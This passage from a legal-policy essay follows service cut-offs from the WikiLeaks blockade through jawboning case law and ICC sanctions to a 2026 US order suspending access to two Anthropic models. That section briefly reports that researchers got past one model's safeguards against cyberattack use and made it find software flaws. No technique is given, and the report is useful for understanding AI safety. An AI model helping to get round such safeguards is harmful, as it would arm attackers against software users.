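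The European Parliament was more sympathetic, and in November 2012 it called for "objective rules" on when card networks may refuse a customer. However, it could only ask the Commission to propose them. The Commission had promised to consider DataCell's reply before making a final decision, according to NDTV's *Card firms' block on WikiLeaks did not break rules* (2012). The following May, EDRi's *Iceland's Supreme Court lifted the financial blocking of Wikileaks* (2013) described the Commission as still allowing the blocking.

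### Other ways to give

Bank transfers to the Wau Holland Foundation worked throughout the blockade. But the average donation in 2010 was 24.70 euros, and a donor outside Europe might have had to pay nearly that much in bank fees to send it. The foundation also lost its charitable status for a time, so German donors could not deduct their gifts from tax. After almost two years of negotiation, the tax authorities restored the status from 2011 onwards but not for 2010, when most of the money had arrived (Wau Holland Stiftung's *WikiLeaks donations now tax deductible EU wide* (2012)).

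Xipwire, an American mobile payment company, offered to take donations soon after the cut-offs. Daly cites the offer as a sign that new companies could enter the market, but doubts that it made much difference, since WikiLeaks still could not raise enough money.

In June 2011 WikiLeaks began to accept bitcoin, a digital currency that people send directly to each other while many computers keep a shared record of the payments. These donations did not pass through a card network or an acquirer, so no card network could block them. But few people owned bitcoin in 2011. Buyers usually had to send ordinary money to an exchange first, and WikiLeaks had to find a way to spend the bitcoin it received or convert it back to ordinary money.

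The Freedom of the Press Foundation came closer to replacing card payments. Its founders included the actor John Cusack, the Electronic Frontier Foundation co-founder John Perry Barlow, and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971. They set it up to collect money for WikiLeaks, and American donors could deduct their gifts from tax. The card companies processed payments to the foundation, which passed the money on.

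PayPal had closed the Wau Holland account, and Visa had shut out DataCell, for much the same arrangement. It is unclear why the companies now let an American press-freedom charity collect donations for WikiLeaks. Two years had passed since the cables, and cutting off a charity with famous founders would have been embarrassing. If the companies had acted in 2010 to protect their brands, they may by then have had the same reason to leave the donations alone.

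Mastercard changed its position in July 2013, two months after Valitor reopened the gateway. The blockade therefore ended for most card donors in mid-2013, without a general ruling that it had been unlawful. The Icelandic judgment did not apply to PayPal, Western Union or Bank of America, which were still on WikiLeaks' list of blockading companies in April 2013. In October 2014, WikiLeaks' donation page offered cards, bank transfers and cheques. It gave no US address for cheques and suggested that Americans try a credit card.

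## Pressure without a legal order

The companies dropped WikiLeaks without a legal order, but amid hostile public statements by officials. How much those statements contributed to the companies' decisions matters legally, because an American court can stop an official from threatening a company but can do very little about a company that drops a customer by choice.

### Persuasion, coercion and compliance in advance

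Informal pressure is an official's attempt to get a company to act without using a legal order. American lawyers often call it jawboning. Sometimes the official only persuades, by arguing or appealing to the company's conscience, and the company can refuse without expecting the government to punish it. The pressure becomes coercion when the official states or hints that refusing will lead to government action, such as a prosecution or the loss of a licence.

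A company can also comply before anyone demands it, by guessing what the government wants or might do. Ethan Zuckerman, a Harvard researcher who studied DDoS attacks, gave an example to Kirchner (2010) in *Why Amazon Caved, and What It Means for the Rest of Us*. The hosting company Bluehost dropped a leading Zimbabwean human rights site because it had misread US sanctions against Robert Mugabe as covering everyone in the country. Zuckerman didn't mention any official asking Bluehost to do this.

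The first distinction is whether an official had asked the company to act before it decided. If one had, and a reasonable company in its position would have expected the government to retaliate if it refused, the official coerced it, however polite the wording. If a reasonable company would not have expected retaliation, the official persuaded it, even if it gave in within the hour. If nobody had asked, the company either complied in advance or had reasons of its own. It had its own reasons if it would have done the same knowing that officials did not care.

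It is hard to show that informal pressure made a company drop a customer, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Motives can also be mixed, since a company that already dislikes a customer needs less pressure to act.

### Why each company withdrew

According to an article in The Hindu, the companies' common explanation was that WikiLeaks had broken their terms of service. But the companies meant quite different things by this.

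| Company | Stated reason | Evidence of official pressure | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | WikiLeaks had no rights to the cables and might endanger people | Senate committee staff asked about the site the day before | Fear of a consumer boycott before Christmas |
| EveryDNS | Attacks on WikiLeaks threatened other customers | None, apart from Lieberman's general call on the same day | The attacks themselves |
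| PayPal | WikiLeaks' activities were illegal, according to a State Department letter | The letter, which was public and not written to PayPal; Lieberman's general call | Caution about its brand and its regulators |
| Mastercard | Illegal activity; later, harm to its brand | Lieberman's general call; talks with congressional staff, by its own account after the decision | Protecting its brand |
| Visa | WikiLeaks had broken its rules | Lieberman's general call; no known direct contact | Protecting its brand, and not wanting to be the last big network serving WikiLeaks |

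PayPal is the clearest case of compliance in advance, since the letter it gave as its reason contained no request to the company. A payment company might well be afraid to keep a customer whom a government lawyer had linked to a crime, whatever a senator wanted, so Benkler overstates the case when he writes that PayPal "certainly thought" it was carrying out the policy Lieberman had called for. But it is hard to believe that PayPal would have acted when it did if it had thought the government was indifferent.

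There are at least two rival explanations for why Amazon cut off WikiLeaks, and neither has much evidence. Zuckerman suspected that Amazon feared a boycott campaign on Fox News just before Christmas, but he told Kirchner that this was speculation he had no way of justifying. The blogger Dave Winer pointed to Amazon's government business, having received a promotional email about the company's cloud services. According to Naughton's *The real reason why Amazon cut off WikiLeaks*, the email said that nearly 20 government agencies were now customers and that the federal government was one of the fastest-growing customer groups. Naughton guessed that Winer was right.

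The email gives Amazon a motive, but Amazon presumably had the same motive in October, when it served the Iraq war logs without complaint. Winer's explanation also differs less from government pressure than it seems to, because a company that drops a customer to avoid annoying a bigger one, the government, is complying in advance, without needing to be threatened.

Human Rights First, an American campaign group, wrote to Amazon asking how it had decided to stop hosting WikiLeaks and which parts of the government had contacted it. Amazon had answered neither question in its public statement, so the cause of its decision remains uncertain.

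Less is known about Visa than about any of the others. It later cited a policy on illegal transactions that did not fit what it had done. It acted a day after Mastercard, which may mean only that neither network wanted to act alone. No internal document or official contact has come to light that would explain Visa's decision.

Tableau, the small company that had displayed WikiLeaks' charts, is the only one that said it acted because of Lieberman's public request. On the available evidence, this was persuasion, since nobody has reported a threat.

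### The Treasury's answer

The government had a formal way to cut WikiLeaks off from American companies. The Treasury keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with, and many foreign companies follow it too. In January 2011 Representative Peter King wrote to the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, asking him to add WikiLeaks and Assange. The Hill's *Treasury* quotes the letter, in which King complained of a "piecemeal approach" and wanted the government to make every effort to "strangle the viability of Assange's organization".

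The Treasury refused within days. A spokesperson told The Hill that the department did "not have evidence at this time" that Assange or WikiLeaks met the criteria for the list. A listing would have given WikiLeaks the same designation as terrorist groups, according to CBS News' *U.S. Treasury*.

The words "at this time" left room for the government to change its mind. Still, the answer came about five weeks after Mastercard and Visa had acted, and it means that the companies were not enforcing an existing ban. The part of the government responsible for deciding whether Americans could pay WikiLeaks looked at the question and found no basis for stopping them, but the payment companies continued to refuse the payments.

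### Benkler's argument

Benkler thinks the affair exposed a way around the US Constitution. His argument has three premises:

1. The government could not lawfully have ordered companies to remove WikiLeaks, or to stop its donations, because of what it published.
2. Private companies, with encouragement from officials, did to WikiLeaks what such an order would have done.
3. Since no official had given an order, no court could review the result.

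He concludes that a government can use its informal influence over companies to silence critics whose speech the First Amendment would otherwise protect. He compares this to the blacklists of the McCarthy years. Congressional hearings and private list-makers named people as communists, and private employers then refused to hire them, so the government did not have to dismiss anyone itself.

Most lawyers who commented at the time agreed that the government could not have ordered the removal. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Reitman and Hofmann, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought the government had no more power over WikiLeaks than over those newspapers. John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told PBS that if the people behind WikiLeaks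 had committed a crime, the government should arrest them. He objected to closing a whole website over some of its contents, since much of the site had nothing to do with the leaks.

Benkler accepts that a court may forbid publication in exceptional cases, such as the sailing dates of troopships. He says the cable that caused the most concern was a February 2009 list of foreign sites whose loss would harm the United States, including a manganese mine in Gabon and a Danish maker of insulin for children. The government said it was a target list for terrorists. A judge might conceivably have considered an order about that one document, but an order to take down everything, or to stop people from donating, would have gone far beyond that.

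The claim that companies did the government's work is weaker. Their withdrawals hurt the website, which was soon back online, much less than a court order might have, but hurt donations much more. Benkler also concedes that the withdrawals were probably not a coordinated campaign. If Visa acted purely to protect its brand, the government did not use it to evade constitutional limits. His argument then shows only that private companies can do things the Constitution forbids the state to do, which is true of most private decisions.

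Benkler is right that no American court could review the withdrawals under the First Amendment, but an ordinary contract claim was still possible, and the Icelandic court that reopened DataCell's card gateway relied on one. Such a claim can succeed only if the contract's terms support it. The Amazon terms that Benkler examined allowed the company to end service at once if it decided, "in our sole discretion", that a customer might be breaking the law. Those terms dated from 6 December 2010, five days after Amazon removed WikiLeaks, and he could not retrieve the earlier version, so his article does not establish whether WikiLeaks had agreed to the same clause.

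Even a promising suit against a company can fail for political reasons. AT&T's customers sued it for helping the government with illegal wiretaps, but Congress gave the company retroactive immunity in 2008, and a court dismissed the case.

The best reply to Benkler is that companies are allowed to choose their customers. Reitman and Hofmann deplored Amazon's decision but wrote that Amazon had a First Amendment right to choose what it published. Zuckerman told Kirchner that Amazon was legally free to remove customers for any reason. He said people treat the web as a public square, when speaking there is more like holding a political rally in a shopping mall. The same freedom lets a host turn away a site full of racist abuse that no government could ban.

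Amazon also had a reason that deserves respect. Its statement, which Roberts quotes, said that human rights organisations had asked WikiLeaks not to release the names of human rights defenders whom their governments might persecute. A server operator who thinks the material hosted there may expose an informant has a moral reason to act, and does not need the level of proof a judge would demand from the government.

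This reason fits Apple, which said when it removed the WikiLeaks app that apps must not put people in harm's way. It does not fit EveryDNS, which took no position on the documents, or PayPal, which cited illegality. Mastercard mentioned endangered lives only later, together with its public image. Refusing donations also would not have removed any names from the internet.

The companies' freedom to choose their customers is a good answer to anyone who says they had no right to drop WikiLeaks, but it doesn't answer Benkler's worry about officials. If the choice belongs to the company, that is a reason to protect it from government threats, as American courts have tried to do.

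### What courts count as a threat

Only one of the leading Supreme Court decisions existed in 2010. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating, and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done. The commission had no power to ban a book or fine anyone, but the distributor stopped selling the listed books. The publishers sued and won, because the Court thought people do not lightly disregard a public officer's thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

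The current test comes from *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, an American gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Officials may still criticise and try to persuade, but the Court wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not made the law clear enough.

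Two appeals court decisions on either side of this line come unusually close to the WikiLeaks affair.

Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard in his official capacity, telling them to stop letting people use their cards on Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried adult ads. He also referred to the federal law on money laundering. Both networks cut Backpage off within days. Dart had no authority to regulate them, but the court in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) found that he had coerced them and ordered him to stop. A Visa executive had sworn that the company did not feel threatened, but the court gave this little weight because a large company is unlikely to admit that it is afraid of a sheriff.

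*Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) arose from a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon about a book that she said spread falsehoods about COVID-19. She called Amazon's promotion of such books "potentially unlawful" and asked it to review its algorithms and report back. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who wrote the book's foreword, and others sued her and were denied an injunction. The court considered the letter's wording and tone, Warren's power over Amazon, whether Amazon had felt threatened, and whether she had mentioned any consequences. It found that Warren could not punish Amazon on her own, that she had named no penalty, and that Amazon had not acted as if it felt threatened.

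A plaintiff must also connect the official to the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), federal officials had for years urged social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not traced particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure started. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

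The case later settled. According to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*, three federal agencies accepted a ten-year ban on threatening five platforms over protected speech, without admitting wrongdoing. The ban covers only the plaintiffs' own posts.

### Lieberman's questions and his public call

No court ruled on what Lieberman did, so any judgment about its legality is a guess. Two parts of his conduct matter, and they support different conclusions.

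His staff questioned Amazon before it removed the site, so the questions could have caused the removal. "Do you plan to take the site down?" is a leading question when a Senate committee asks it, and Amazon's managers could easily have imagined a hearing if they gave the wrong answer. But Warren's letter was much longer and harsher, and it suggested that Amazon might be breaking the law. If that letter was lawful persuasion, the staff's questions almost certainly were too, unless the staff said something on the telephone that nobody has reported.

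Lieberman was blunter in his public statement. He told other companies to end their relationship with WikiLeaks "immediately" and called its acts illegal. A nervous lawyer might have read this as a hint that companies helping WikiLeaks were accomplices, and a similar hint was part of what made Dart's letters coercive. But Lieberman cited no criminal law that applied to the companies and threatened no consequence. As a committee chairman, he had more power than an ordinary senator because he could hold hearings and demand documents, but he could not prosecute or fine anyone.

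Amazon's denial that the inquiry had influenced it would have hurt WikiLeaks in court, but *Backpage* shows that such a denial need not defeat a claim. Causation would have been a bigger obstacle for most of the withdrawals. EveryDNS could cite the attacks as its reason, and the card networks could cite their brands, so a judge applying *Murthy* would have wanted evidence that Lieberman's call made the difference. Tableau had admitted that the call was the cause, but there was no threat. WikiLeaks would have needed to show both a threat and a causal link in the same case, and the public evidence does not establish both for any company.

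Benkler took a similar view in 2011, before four of these five decisions. He thought suits against officials would be extremely difficult without a "smoking gun", and suggested a claim for tortious interference with a contract instead. WikiLeaks would have had to show that Lieberman knew of its contracts and intentionally and improperly interfered with them, causing a company to end them and WikiLeaks to suffer loss. Benkler expected it to be hard to show that scolding a company is "improper" or that it caused anything. He mainly hoped that such a suit might last long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal documents.

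The Federal Tort Claims Act poses another problem, which he does not raise. When someone sues a federal official over a wrong of this kind committed on the job, the act normally makes the government the defendant instead, and it excludes claims for interference with contracts. Lieberman's lawyers would probably have used it to get the case dismissed before WikiLeaks saw any documents.

### Phone apps and immigration agents

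The law professor Clay Calvert considered another case inevitable after *Murthy* and *Vullo* (Calvert 2026, *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*). Two followed, both about tools for tracking Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an iPhone app on which people reported where they had seen ICE agents. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app from their App Store", and that Apple had done so. Apple described the contact differently, saying it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, in a statement quoted in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025). *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple still gave safety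 as the reason almost a year later, citing concerns, including the administration's, after a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas that left two detainees dead.

Apple acknowledged that officials had contacted it, whereas Amazon denied that the inquiry had played any part in its decision. Apple may instead have been applying its existing rules. Tsai, a software developer, was surprised that the app had lasted so long, because Apple already banned apps for reporting drink-driving checkpoints.

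ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued in December 2025. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that nothing its officials had said could reasonably count as a threat. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, Aaron replied that the government had caused the app's removal, because Bondi had said publicly that she demanded it and that Apple had complied. The suit was still ongoing in mid-November 2026.

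The other case moved faster. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group for reporting ICE sightings around Chicago, and Mark Hodges made Eyes Up, an app that stores videos of ICE operations. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. In February 2026 Rosado, together with Hodges's company, sued Bondi and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary. Their complaint centres on *Vullo* and its rule that officials may not do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly (*Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026)).

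Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for them in April. The part of the decision published by Reason (2026) relies on *Backpage*. Bondi and Noem, like Dart, had demanded the removals rather than requested them, and had hinted that the companies might be criminal accomplices if they refused. The evidence included Bondi's remark to Fox News, although it was about ICEBlock, not either of the plaintiffs' tools. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) contrasts the ruling with *Murthy*, in which the plaintiffs had too little evidence of coercion to establish standing to sue.

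Bondi had in effect supplied the direct evidence that Benkler thought a plaintiff would need. The ruling is therefore encouraging for people whom officials target openly, but less useful against officials who make threats by telephone and keep quiet about them. Lieberman also publicly claimed credit for Amazon's decision, but his staff admitted only to asking a question.

### Why a right against the state does not bind a supplier

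The injunction that Alonso issued on 5 May 2026 forbids officials to take any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook or Apple into suppressing the group or the app. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also required the government to send written notice to everyone it had contacted at the two companies about the removals. In November the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to *VICTORY*, a statement by FIRE, the free-speech group whose lawyers had brought the case.

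The order does not require Facebook or Apple to restore anything. Neither company was a party to the suit, as Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for 'Coercing' the Suppression of ICE Videos* notes. The law professor Eric Goldman explains that the judge could not have compelled them anyway, because they make their own editorial decisions about what to carry. In *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, Goldman (2026) adds that the government had already won in practice by keeping both tools out of use for months.

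A lawyer for the plaintiffs was more hopeful. He told The Indiana Lawyer that Apple and Facebook had not objected to the tools before the government stepped in, which suggests they might take them back. Apple had told Hodges that Eyes Up broke its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" and rejected his appeal. In mid-November 2026, The Indianapolis Focal reported in *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) that the app was still available on its own website and in Google's app store.

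By then, those alternatives had helped Eyes Up more than the judgment had. ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so it depended on Apple for distribution. Tsai thought that people who already had the app could probably keep using it, but that it would eventually stop working without updates.

The First Amendment limits what the government may do. It begins "Congress shall make no law", as Zuckerman reminded readers who accused Amazon of violating it. A court can use it to stop an official from pressuring a company, but the company still decides whether to serve the customer. It may refuse again because it has grown cautious or never liked the customer.

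Constitutional rights in a host country usually have the same limit, as Swedish lawyers had said of Sweden's protection for sources. Some countries go further. German courts consider constitutional rights when they interpret private contracts, and in 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore a small far-right party's page until the European elections ended. But even there, a customer needs a court with power over the supplier, and a supplier with no business in the country can often ignore the court.

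A customer that moves abroad can also lose its rights at home. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Under that rule, a foreign publisher in WikiLeaks' position might be unable to bring a First Amendment case, however openly an American official had threatened its suppliers. An American host could sue over its own rights, but a host that has just given in to a senator is unlikely to do so. American readers could try to sue, but they would have to establish standing under *Murthy*.

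The operators of an AI system who moved it abroad could face the same obstacle. They would first have to persuade an American court that running the system counted as speech. Even then, if they had set themselves up as a foreign organisation to escape American law, they might have no constitutional claim against an American official who pressed their chip supplier or cloud host to drop them.

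## Orders from the provider's own government

Senator Lieberman could only ask companies to drop WikiLeaks, but a government can order companies under its jurisdiction to stop serving someone. Such an order takes effect abroad without the host country's police or courts, because the company has to obey it wherever its servers are and wherever the customer lives.

A binding order also removes alternatives that WikiLeaks still had. After Amazon dropped the site, another American host could lawfully have taken it. When the US government forbids American companies to serve a customer, they all have to stop at once, so the customer can't switch from one to another. Even a service with dozens of suppliers can become a chokepoint for that customer if most of the suppliers are American.

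The US government already had this power in 2010, but the Treasury declined to use it against WikiLeaks. In 2025 and 2026 the government used such powers against an international court in the Netherlands and against two AI models made by an American company. Both times, people in Europe who had broken no European law lost services they relied on.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

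The International Criminal Court, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The United States is not among its 125 member countries. The court still claims jurisdiction over citizens of non-members, including Americans and Israelis, if they commit these crimes on a member's territory. EJIL:Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) sets out the American objection that no country's citizens should answer to an international court that the country has not accepted. The court's defenders reply that any country may try foreigners for such crimes, and that a group of countries can hand this power to a court they share.

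In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorises sanctions on foreigners who take part in investigating or prosecuting Americans, or citizens of certain allies, without the consent of the suspect's country.

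The first person on the list was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By August 2026 the State Department had added nine judges, two deputy prosecutors, a trial lawyer, a United Nations expert on Palestine and three Palestinian human rights groups, according to No Peace Without Justice's *US Sanctions Against ICC President Tomoko Akane* (2026). In October it added the court itself.

Verfassungsblog's *The Sanctioning of Law* (2025) explains that a listing bars Americans and American companies from providing funds, goods or services to the listed person, or accepting any from them. They must also freeze any property they hold for that person. The rules forbid transactions that pass through the United States and dealings with any company that is at least half owned by listed people. The Treasury can grant exceptions, called licences. These rules do not directly bind a French bank or a Dutch shop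 that deals in euros with a listed judge.

### A judge without a Visa card

On 20 August 2025, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the panel that issued the warrants. His bank then cancelled his Visa card because Visa is an American system, according to Justice Info's *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. He also lost access to Amazon and Airbnb. Corlin reports in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* that he booked a hotel in France through the American company Expedia, which cancelled the reservation within hours.

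Some of these losses followed directly from American law, and others were over-compliance.

| Loss | Who refused | Did US law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guillou's Visa card | His bank | Yes for Visa, and the card does not work without Visa |
| Hotel booking in France | Expedia | Yes |
| Amazon and Airbnb accounts | The companies themselves | Yes |
| Online orders delivered by UPS | UPS, an American carrier | Yes, though the shop could use another carrier |
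| Colleagues' bank transfers | The recipient's bank | No, if the bank was European and the payment stayed out of the US |
| The UN expert's account | Her Italian bank | No |

The manager of the Italian bank said he regretted closing the account and asked politicians to do something about it. He presumably feared for the bank's American business. Foreign banks need accounts at American banks to handle dollars, and an American bank may close the account of a foreign bank it considers risky.

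Campaigners disagree about whether European banks also risk secondary sanctions, which are sanctions on those who deal with someone already listed. No Peace Without Justice says the problem is compliance risk "rather than secondary sanctions in law". The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) says that non-Americans are exposed to secondary sanctions. The coalition's reading is closer to the text of the executive order, which allows the government to list people who give material support to a listed person. But none of the 17 people and groups listed by August 2026 was a bank, so European banks were protecting themselves against sanctions that the US government could impose but had not yet imposed on any bank.

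Guillou had strong host-country protection. He was a citizen of the European Union, where no authority had accused him of anything, and a treaty between his employer and the Netherlands obliged the Dutch government to protect the employer's staff. But these protections could not make Visa process his payments. International card systems carried two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area in the first half of 2024, according to European Central Bank figures in Agence Europe's *Sanctioned by US, ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns*. Guillou said he could cope because he remembered living in the 1990s, but that for a 25-year-old whose entire life is online, the sanctions would be "a true civil death".

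### The prosecutor's mailbox

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account, the best known and most disputed of the court's losses. European politicians cited this as proof that an American company could cut off an institution in Europe. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) repeats their claim that Microsoft cancelled the account, but dates the event to 2026.

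Microsoft has said it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it acknowledged that the sanctioned official had lost his access. It also said it had been in touch with the court throughout.

Both versions can be true, since the court could keep its service while one user lost his mailbox. It is still unclear who decided to close the mailbox. If Microsoft did, it was probably obeying the sanctions, because an email account is a service to a listed person. If the court did, it may have given up one account to keep Microsoft's software for everyone else. The episode shows that sanctions on one person can affect an institution's computer system, but it is poor evidence that Microsoft cut off the institution.

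That became a more serious possibility on 9 October 2026, when the Treasury put the whole court on its sanctions list. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the aim was to cripple the court's ability to operate. *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, lists four licences issued the same day. One covers the transactions that keep the court running and lasts 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The others cover telecommunications and business software, staff pensions, and the court's detainees.

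Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, reports that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and gave them six months to end their business with it. That account is too broad. According to a Dutch newspaper report cited in Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a software licence with no end date allows American firms to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software.

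So the court can probably keep Microsoft after April, but only while the Treasury leaves the licence in place. The temporary licence is also a bargaining tool. The State Department said the 180 days would give the court's members time to make progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

### Two AI models switched off in an evening

The order of June 2026 named two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no customers. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, had released both on 9 June, and they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using it in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

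At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Many requests also do not come from an identifiable person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos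 5*, notes that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, so one American firm's account may carry requests from employees of many nationalities.

Americans therefore lost access even though the order did not forbid it. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that even the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency that was using Mythos, was affected. Anthropic had no narrower way to obey the order that day, though the result looks like over-compliance. Its older models stayed available to everyone.

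The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify flaws in software. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the method allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and that weaker models, including a competitor's, had found the same ones in its tests. If those tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to keep the capability from attackers.

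### An export licence for a chatbot

The government never published the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces under a 2018 law. Three features of these rules would explain the order:

1. They cover technology and information as well as physical goods.
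2. They treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
3. They let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public notice or comment.

The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export is the doubtful step. A model's weights are clearly technology, but Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers that ran it, and a user in Paris only sent a question and received an answer. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend them to such use.

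The department could have argued that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, were themselves controlled technology. But this argument would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the power to send these letters concerns activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

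The order took effect without a court ruling on whether it was lawful. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated, and the 2018 law exempts most decisions of this kind from ordinary judicial review.

### How access came back

Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Nextgov puts their number at around 100. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that neither model needed an export licence any longer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

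By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government testing. It said these promises partly continued earlier cooperation. But the government was keeping Anthropic's best products off the market while they negotiated, so it is hard to call the result entirely voluntary.

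Foreign customers had little influence on the outcome. The British government asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also appealed to the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access without American permission.

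### Was it a "kill switch"?

Several European politicians thought so. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, said the order disproved the claim that Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, also uses the term, and describes access to AI as a foreign-policy lever that the United States can pull alone, with immediate effect and no meaningful recourse for anyone else.

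Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was aimed at Europe. Christakis starts from reports that the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners. When that failed, the government needed a legal tool, but American law has no clear power to recall an AI model from the domestic market. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing what companies produce. Export controls were available immediately, but they work by separating Americans from foreigners, which on this account is why the order mentioned foreign nationals.

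Christakis is probably right that the government was not trying to deprive Europe while sparing its own citizens, since the shutdown also hit the National Security Agency. However, his argument depends on press reports of private conversations, and the flat refusal to exempt Britain suggests that allies' needs counted for little once the order was in place.

The motive made no difference to a European bank that had been using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in its software. "Kill switch" is a fair name for the event in the sense that one government could make a model unavailable worldwide in a few hours, but it is misleading if it suggests that officials could turn off the machines themselves. They sent a letter, which worked because Anthropic was an American company that controlled every copy its customers used.

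### Compared with 2010

OVH could leave the decision about WikiLeaks to judges, but an American company that receives a binding order from its government breaks the law if it keeps serving the customer while waiting for a court ruling. The supplier's principles and its contract with the customer, which mattered so much in 2010, then offer little protection. A binding order gives the customer something to challenge in court, which Benkler thought was missing in the WikiLeaks affair. Three of the International Criminal Court's judges are suing the US government over their sanctions and the executive order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. But a lawsuit does not by itself suspend the sanctions.

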